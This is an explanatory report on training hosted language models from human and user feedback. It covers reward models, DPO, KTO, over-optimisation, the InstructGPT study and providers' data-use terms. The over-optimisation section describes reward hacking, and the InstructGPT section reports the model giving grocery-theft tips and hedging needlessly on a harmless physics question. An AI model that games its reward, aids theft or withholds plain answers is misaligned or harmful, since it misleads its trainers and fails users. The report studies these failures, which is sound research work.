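# Tuning a hosted language model with feedback from users and paid labellers

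## How human judgments become a training signal

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. A model trained only to do this makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers therefore train their models further, in a stage called post-training, which relies partly on people's judgments of the model's answers.

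A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. The provider can therefore log what people ask for, which is hard to guess in advance, and can replace the model for everyone at once, whether the new version is better or worse. A developer who publishes a model for download can do neither, because the copies send no data back and old ones stay in use. Hosting lets the provider repeatedly collect requests and reactions, train on them and replace the model.

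Suppose a travel company pays OpenAI for access to a model and builds a booking assistant on it. OpenAI is the provider, the travel company is the API customer, and the traveller who types a question is the user. If the terms of service allow it, a labeller, paid to judge answers under written instructions, may later read that question and choose between two replies. The labeller has to guess what the traveller wanted. In their paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this guess can differ from what the writer of a prompt meant.

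### What each form of feedback can tell a trainer

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. Unlike a score, it shows what a whole good answer looks like. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of training by imitation. The training raises the probability of the human's text, but it cannot treat an invented fact as a worse departure from that text than a harmless synonym. It also pushes the model to copy careless demonstrations along with careful ones.

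A comparison is a judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. To make one, a labeller needs neither a fixed standard nor the ability to write the better answer. But a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is, or whether either answer is good. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports cases in which one answer was rated higher but the other won when people ranked the two. People who rated answers one at a time explained what was good about each, while people who ranked them explained the differences, for instance that the loser sounded "a bit unnatural".

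A single rating, such as a thumbs-up or a mark out of seven, scores one answer on its own. Such ratings are easy to collect, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), but they distinguish poorly between answers of similar quality because raters don't compare the answers side by side. Two replies can both get a thumbs-up even if every reader would prefer the same one.

Scores and rankings also don't show what is wrong with an answer. Written feedback can, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey, gives the example "Misses the ethical concerns". Writing such feedback takes labellers about three times as long as stating a preference, according to a figure in *RLHF Deciphered*. An algorithm also can't maximise a sentence, so the trainer has to convert the feedback, for example by having someone rewrite the answer and then recording the new version as better than the old. *Mapping out the Space of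 Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly treats corrections as feedback that trainers generally combine with other kinds.

User behaviour is the cheapest source of feedback. Providers can learn from whether users copy an answer, edit it, rephrase the question or leave, much as search engines learned from clicks long before chatbots. The term "user signals" can cover these acts, ratings, follow-up messages and anything else a user does that the provider interprets as a judgment of the answer. The main weakness is that providers can misinterpret these signals, since someone who stops typing may have found the answer or given up. Users also judge only what they can see at the time, so mistakes that surface a week later don't appear in the log.

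### The standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses demonstrations and comparisons to change a model in three steps. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, a task small enough to show the parts of the method clearly.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on demonstrations. Here the demonstrations were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The resulting model attempts the task and is the starting point for all the later steps.

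In the second step the trainer builds a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries and trained the reward model to predict which one the labeller had picked. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

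P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeller prefers A. The reward model's penalty in training is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeller picked B, it is 1.31, and the update shifts the scores more strongly, in B's favour.

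Only the difference between the two scores matters, so 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%. The zero point is arbitrary, and comparing scores across prompts means little. The size of the gap depends on how often people agree, which a single comparison can't show. A flaw that nearly everyone notices, such as clumsy layout, therefore produces a wider gap than a serious factual error that half the labellers miss.

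The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person has to read these answers, which is why some tens of thousands of comparisons can steer a much larger amount of training. The quantity to be maximised is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

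reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π_start(y|x) is the probability under the fine-tuned model from step one. The trainer sets β. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The deduction is usually called the KL penalty because the average of that logarithm over the answers the new model produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here measured in nats.

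Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty for two purposes. It keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty preserves fluency but does not correct a wrong goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which reports an earlier OpenAI project, describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while the training still held the model near natural language. The model produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labellers' standards.

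With the correct sign, the method worked well. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only from demonstrations. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the feedback-trained models' results by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

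Trainers can repeat the second and third steps with on-policy data, meaning answers from the current version of the model. Lambert writes that in today's post-training, this kind of preference training comes between instruction tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is used largely for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Pairs, thumbs and the methods that fit them

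A comparison fits the pairwise formula directly, and the formula also permits a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Turned around, the same equation gives the score in terms of the model:

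r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation. But the pairwise formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. This leaves a loss that the trainer can apply directly to the language model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently has the order wrong. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO or better. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed file of comparisons, so it gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer that the model begins to give during training.

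A thumbs-up rates a single answer. The pairwise reward model and DPO both need two answers to compare, so neither can use it as it stands. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers are usually in this situation, because users give thumbs for free but seldom judge two answers to the same prompt.

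One remedy is to train a classifier that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up from the prompt and the answer, and to use its output as the reward. Some requests get a thumbs-up whatever the answer, and others come from people who are already annoyed. When the same person compares two answers to the same prompt, these effects cancel out. With single ratings, the classifier has to separate them from the quality of the answer, usually after seeing each request only once.

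The other remedy is to train the language model on the thumbs directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method for this and named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO uses the same log ratio as DPO, but compares it with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted:

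value of a liked answer = sigmoid(β · (log ratio − z))

value of a disliked answer = sigmoid(β · (z − log ratio))

Training raises both values. A crude change that makes a liked answer more likely along with many others also raises z and gains nothing, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answer. Separate weights for the two kinds of example let the trainer compensate when thumbs-up ratings are much more common than thumbs-down, or the reverse. Because the sigmoid is flat at both ends, an example far out of line with the model's current behaviour has little effect on training. This helps when a user pressed the wrong button, but it also means the model learns little from some correctly labelled examples that are hard.

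Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO and got better results than with DPO, even after discarding 90% of the liked answers in one data set. In another test they kept one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. These results establish that pairs are not necessary, but they are weaker evidence about real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since the experiments used research data sets made for comparisons. The researchers recommend KTO for yes-or-no feedback, especially when it is lopsided, and expect DPO to do better on comparisons that contain little noise or contradiction.

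### Over-optimisation

Every method above trains the model on an imperfect measure of what people want. Over-optimisation means training so hard on that measure that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. It is one form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking has also appeared in products that learn from user signals.

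The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold model's scores changed. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

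The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = a/2b, and going further makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve and did not lead to a better one, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

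Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality still rises.

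Later studies have found the same rise and fall in other settings. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the pattern in DPO and two related methods. Models allowed to drift further from their starting point often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The problem was milder in larger models. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes. The pattern also appears with reward models that write out their reasoning before they score. These do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model is trained against them.

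Fresh feedback helps up to a point. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same drift into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add an amount proportional to log k, so each extra round should add less than the last. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation declined from round to round but did not disappear, and for most variants the gains shrank after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

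More comparisons also help only slowly, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a reason. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2, and even that assumes every answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. The safe amount of drift grows with the logarithm of M, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely matched the predicted shape, even when noise flipped a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the evidence for slow improvement is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

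Some large-scale recipes for training models to reason now leave out the drift penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which adds that confining a model to a smaller region does not correct a wrong reward. One of the recipes it cites bases its rewards on fixed rules, so there is no learned score to drift away from. For learned rewards, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from periodically resetting the reference point to the current model than from a fixed or steadily weakening penalty.

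Experiments with gold models treat the gold model's verdict as correct by definition, so their curves show only how far a proxy departs from its labels. Gao and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their own work. When a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right, the label itself is wrong, and that error adds to those the experiments measured.

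## InstructGPT, customers' prompts and forty paid labellers (2020–2022)

In 2020 developers usually improved language models by making them bigger. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year and sold access to it through an API. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It wrote fluent prose and could translate, summarise or answer questions if the prompt contained a few worked examples.

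Without such help, GPT-3 often ignored the request. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, gives an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If a customer asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model may well reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old, because a list of such requests is a likely continuation of the prompt. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was given a recipe for stuffed courgettes and told to turn it into a shopping list, but it supplied the next step of the recipe, with the oven temperature and baking time.

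Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, later said in a talk that businesses needed "a surprising amount of work" to make GPT-3 reliable enough for a commercial product, and sometimes couldn't do it at all (summarised by Andresen (2022) in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*). When OpenAI was about to launch the API, a team member suggested developing a friendlier way to use the models. The result was InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained them further in the same three steps as its Reddit summariser: demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

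### Prompts from customers, judgments from contractors

Unlike the summariser, which had one task, a general assistant needs practice on whatever people might ask, and OpenAI could sample such requests from its own API. At first, customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so the labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were tasks they made up, some were instructions with several example questions and answers, and some fitted the uses that businesses had described when they applied for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on labellers' answers and put it on the API in January 2021. Customers now had a reason to write instructions, and their prompts to this model became the main source for later training.

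OpenAI collected those prompts only in the Playground, a web page where customers try out models by hand, and not from customers' finished products. Whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model there, a notice warned that OpenAI could use the prompts to train future models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that consent was easier to get in the Playground, but the restriction also affected whose requests the model learned from. The travel company's developer could contribute many prompts by trying out sample questions in the Playground, while travellers who typed questions into the company's booking assistant contributed none.

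The team kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, so no heavy user could dominate, and dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another. It removed personal information from the training prompts. It also split the data by customer, so nobody with prompts in the training set appeared in the validation or test sets. A customer may reuse a template with different contents, so a random split could have tested the model on near copies of its training prompts.

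The training data came to three sets of prompts:

| Dataset | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | An order of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers' own prompts made up 89% of the demonstrations, partly because the team built several training examples from each instruction that came with example questions. Customers' prompts made up 80% of the rankings and all of the last set, in which the reward model scored the answers. About 5,000 customers contributed to that last set, with an average of six prompts each. Customers asked for new text, such as an advertisement or a reply to an email, in 46% of their requests. Another 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas.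 At least 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to write the demonstrations, rank the answers and later grade the finished models. For customers' prompts, the contractors had only the text to work from. The researchers asked them to infer what the customer wanted, even if the question was badly worded, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Some prompts contain few clues. The full text of one example in the paper, which the researchers invented to resemble real prompts, is "start with where".

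Labellers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but they could also misread a prompt without noticing. Suppose a shop owner asks for a description of a kettle. The owner may want three dry lines for a catalogue, while the labeller pictures an advertisement and picks the livelier answer. Nothing in the data marks that comparison as a mistake, so it trains the reward model to favour lively answers to such requests. The team also stopped asking labellers to flag potentially harmful answers, because this required too much speculation about how customers would use the text.

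Labellers also judged the finished models' outputs in the main tests. If they shared a misreading of what customers wanted, a model that followed it would get better test results as well as a higher reward.

### Ranking several answers at once

A labeller first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained sexual content. The labeller then ranked all the answers to that prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Collecting comparisons this way is much faster than showing labellers two answers at a time. Labellers could declare ties, which the team left out of training.

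Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking of nine answers carry much less information than 36 from separate prompts. The top answer wins eight of them, all based on one person's reading of one prompt. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer could be used in up to eight separate updates during a single pass through the data. The reward model overfitted, matching the training rankings closely but predicting new ones less accurately.

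The team fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same update. They calculated the penalty for each pair with the pairwise formula, then averaged the penalties over the ranking so that a prompt with nine answers didn't count six times as much as a prompt with four. This also saved computation, because the reward model scored each of the nine answers once and the team reused those scores in all 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on comparisons kept out of training.

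OpenAI used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for language models of every size, because training a reward model with 175 billion was less stable. Most of the ranked answers came from models that had learned only from demonstrations, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The final reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt, with the weight β of the drift penalty set to 0.02. Labellers gave poor marks to models trained with no penalty and to those trained with one a hundred times as strong.

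### What labellers and customers preferred

In the main test, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, at 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points.

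GPT-3 does better with examples in the prompt, so the researchers also tested it with a prefix meant to make it follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that scored highest with the reward model. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with this prefix, down from 85% without it. This indicates that some of InstructGPT's advantage came from abilities GPT-3 already had but didn't use unprompted. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement, describes the whole method as a way to "unlock" such abilities. A customer who spent more than an hour on a prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

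The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because customers had written them for an earlier version of it, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

Labellers also found specific improvements. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also more likely to keep to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or less. The size of the gain in general truthfulness is less clear. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the conference version, they wrote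 only "more often", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when the researchers asked for offensive text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It also showed no improvement on two tests of social bias. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model that had become better at following instructions of every kind.

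Some faults probably came from the labelling rules. During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. InstructGPT gave practical tips when asked for ways to steal from a grocery store. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers rewarded such caution because their instructions told them to value humility about what one knows.

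There is less evidence from customers themselves, and the two accounts cited here give no figures. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, and Leike told Kahn that customers in the beta test much preferred it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) likewise reports that customers on average preferred to use it, but that some found it significantly less creative than the original models, something OpenAI hadn't learned from its benchmarks.

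Customers also used different models from those in the paper. OpenAI said it trained the API versions on the same human feedback, but by a "slightly different" method. It later said that two of them, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were trained to imitate demonstrations, as well as model answers that labellers had marked 7 out of 7. Customers' approval of these models therefore supports the use of labellers' judgments but is not evidence for the paper's reinforcement learning step.

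### What the prompts added

Developers could already train a model to follow instructions without paying labellers. FLAN and T0 were public collections that paired instructions with language tasks, such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues trained separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and used their reward model to pick the best version from each run. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

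Those two figures mix the effect of the data with the effect of reinforcement learning, which only InstructGPT had. It is fairer to compare the FLAN and T0 models with the model trained only on demonstrations, because all three learned by imitation. The FLAN model won about 30% of comparisons with the demonstration model and the T0 model won about 27%, although the demonstration model was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples and the other two on a million.

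Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the kinds of task. Public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also doubt that public datasets can match the variety of real requests.

Most of the demonstrations, however, answered prompts that labellers had written, so their advantage can't come mainly from customers' own words. It shows the value of having people write answers to tasks chosen to resemble what customers wanted. Applications for API access had helped the labellers choose those tasks. To isolate the value of customers' actual prompts, the team would have had to repeat the later steps with labellers' prompts alone, and the paper contains no such experiment.

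InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. According to Andresen, Long Ouyang suspected that this benefit also came from customers, through the diversity of their uses, but wasn't sure. The ability had limits. When asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, the model wrote one mostly in English.

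### The cost in money and lost skills

InstructGPT was cheap by the standards of its time. Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. OpenAI estimated that the human work took about 20,000 hours. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the labellers' pay. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* (2023) profiles Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, one of the contractors thanked by name in the InstructGPT paper. At $15 an hour, 20,000 hours would cost $300,000, but that rate is for work on OpenAI's models in general, and labellers in other countries may have earned a different amount.

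There was also a cost in performance. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at several standard tests, a loss that the researchers call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing in some of the text from GPT-3's original training:

objective = penalised reward + γ · log π(original text)

The penalised reward is the one from the standard pipeline. The added term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, with a weight γ of 27.8. Labellers' preferences hardly changed when the team added this term, and the name InstructGPT refers to the models that had it. The results for the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt, were as follows:

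| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning without original text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Counting and arithmetic from a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

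Higher scores are better, and the last row is the percentage of correct answers. The added text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation but little of it on DROP, where much of the loss was already present after training on demonstrations. With a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points on DROP, which suggests that part of the loss lay in the form of the answers. In the smallest model, raising β, the strength of the drift penalty, to a hundred times its usual value greatly lowered the reward without restoring the lost scores.

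These losses seem to have mattered little to customers, who mostly wanted other things from the API. The complaint about creativity was more relevant to them, and none of the public tests had measured creativity.

### How far the labellers agreed

Pairs of labellers from the training team agreed about which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

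Disagreement among labellers limits how well any reward model can predict their choices, and the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread. If labellers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree about 73% of the time. A perfect reward model would also predict about 73% of their choices, because it could do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. If instead the same share p of labellers chose the more popular answer on every pair, the agreement rate would be p² + (1 − p)². This equals 72.6% when p is about 0.84, so a perfect reward model could predict about 84% of choices. The actual ceiling presumably lies between these two cases.

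To measure accuracy, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose other judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of the held-out group. Both figures are reasonably close to the ceiling. The reward models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance with new labellers, so most of what they had learned was common to the labellers.

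The researchers also hired a separate group of labellers who produced no training data and took no screening test. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened training labellers did.

These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely adapted to the tastes of 40 individuals. They don't extend to people in general, because the held-out labellers came from the same two companies as the others. All five groups in the accuracy test had also passed the same screening, in which OpenAI looked for candidates who ranked answers much as its own researchers did. It was also easy to agree that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3, since GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, so that agreement is weaker evidence of how people would choose between two competent answers.

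Labellers can also agree with each other and still be wrong about what the customer wanted. If two labellers both picture an advertisement when the shop owner wanted a catalogue entry, a reward model that predicts their choice is still scored as accurate. Only the owner could correct them, and the study didn't ask the people who had written the prompts.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues write that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of particular people, and they do not claim that it learned "human values". These people included roughly 40 labellers, 19 of whom answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Among those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and none were 65 or over.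 Nearly 90% had a university degree. Half were men and 44% were women.

More than half of the respondents (53%) described themselves as Southeast Asian and 32% as white. The Southeast Asian share may be too high, because the survey results list no South Asian category and the Bangladeshi respondents may have chosen the nearest option. With so few respondents, one person accounts for more than five percentage points. The survey doesn't cover the half of the team who didn't reply. It does show that people from the Philippines and Bangladesh had a large part in judging answers to requests that were almost all in English.

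The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions, revised them during the project and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They also chose the labellers, partly by how often candidates agreed with them about which answers were best and which passages were sensitive. For legal reasons OpenAI couldn't select contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The labels therefore reflect both the contractors' judgment and OpenAI's, and the two can't be separated in the data. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions would change the labels and the resulting model.

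Customers influenced the model through the requests they sent. Their interests can differ from those of the people who use the products they build with the API. The researchers give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted businesses and developers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the list towards the company's contacts.

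Even with a larger team of labellers, OpenAI would still have had to choose between conflicting views. Ouyang and colleagues argue that when people disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest giving more weight to a minority group's judgments when a text affects that group most. They also propose models that different groups could adjust to their own values. They warn, however, that such models could still affect people outside the group, and that someone would have to decide which groups to include.

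## Which data providers may use, and how API customers tune models themselves (2023–2026)

When OpenAI collected prompts for InstructGPT, a notice in the Playground warned customers that it might train on what they typed. On 1 March 2023 it reversed the default for the whole API, and since then it has trained on API customers' prompts and the model's answers only if the customer opts in. The website Stealth Cloud attributes the change to a backlash from business customers. The travel company, for example, might object because its prompts could contain its negotiated fares or its travellers' passport numbers.

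By then OpenAI could also draw on conversations from ChatGPT, which it had opened to the public in November 2022, and it continued to train on those chats unless the user opted out. The new rule therefore shifted the supply of training data from businesses towards individuals. For example, a traveller's question about a flight may help train the next model if they ask ChatGPT, but usually won't if they ask the travel company's assistant.

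### Defaults, opt-ins and opt-outs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini, also treat businesses and individuals differently. Google further distinguishes between paid and unpaid use of its API.

| Service | Does the provider train on conversations by default? | How to change this | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No | The organisation can opt in | 2026 |
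| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | The user can turn off a setting | 2026 |
| Anthropic API and business plans | No | The organisation can opt in | 2025 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Depends on a setting that users had to confirm | The user can change the setting | 2025 |
| Gemini API, paid | No | Not applicable | 2025 |
| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, in most countries | The customer can move to a paid service | 2025 |
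| Gemini app | Yes, for adults | The user can stop Google saving activity | 2025 |

OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes separate settings that let customers share feedback from the Playground, the data they use to test and tune models, and ordinary traffic. All the settings are off by default, and only an owner of the organisation's account can turn them on. The owner can limit sharing to selected projects, so the travel company could share an internal tool's traffic and withhold its travellers' conversations.

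OpenAI offers free usage in exchange for some of this data. Eligible customers who share their traffic get up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts if they are in the lower usage tiers. Customers who share their evaluations can run up to seven a week for free. By sharing, the customer confirms that it has the necessary permissions, so OpenAI relies on the travel company to have obtained any consent needed from travellers, who may never have dealt with OpenAI directly.

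Google treats data from its unpaid API more like data from a consumer product. Under its 2025 terms, Google could use prompts and answers to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them after Google had separated them from the customer's account. Google warned customers not to submit confidential or personal information. It didn't use prompts and answers from the paid service to improve its products, and it extended the paid service's data protections to unpaid use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

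Training on individual users' conversations is usually on by default. In OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off stops OpenAI from training on new conversations but doesn't delete saved ones. OpenAI also doesn't train on temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history. Some products have their own controls, such as the separate setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for the extra material in a user's coding environment. OpenAI may train on sessions in a special-access cybersecurity programme even if the main setting is off.

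Opting out later has limited effect on data OpenAI has already collected. Under its *US privacy policy* of 10 September 2026, OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions that include chats it has already stripped of identifying details and disconnected from the account for model improvement. A provider also can't simply remove the effect of one conversation from a trained model.

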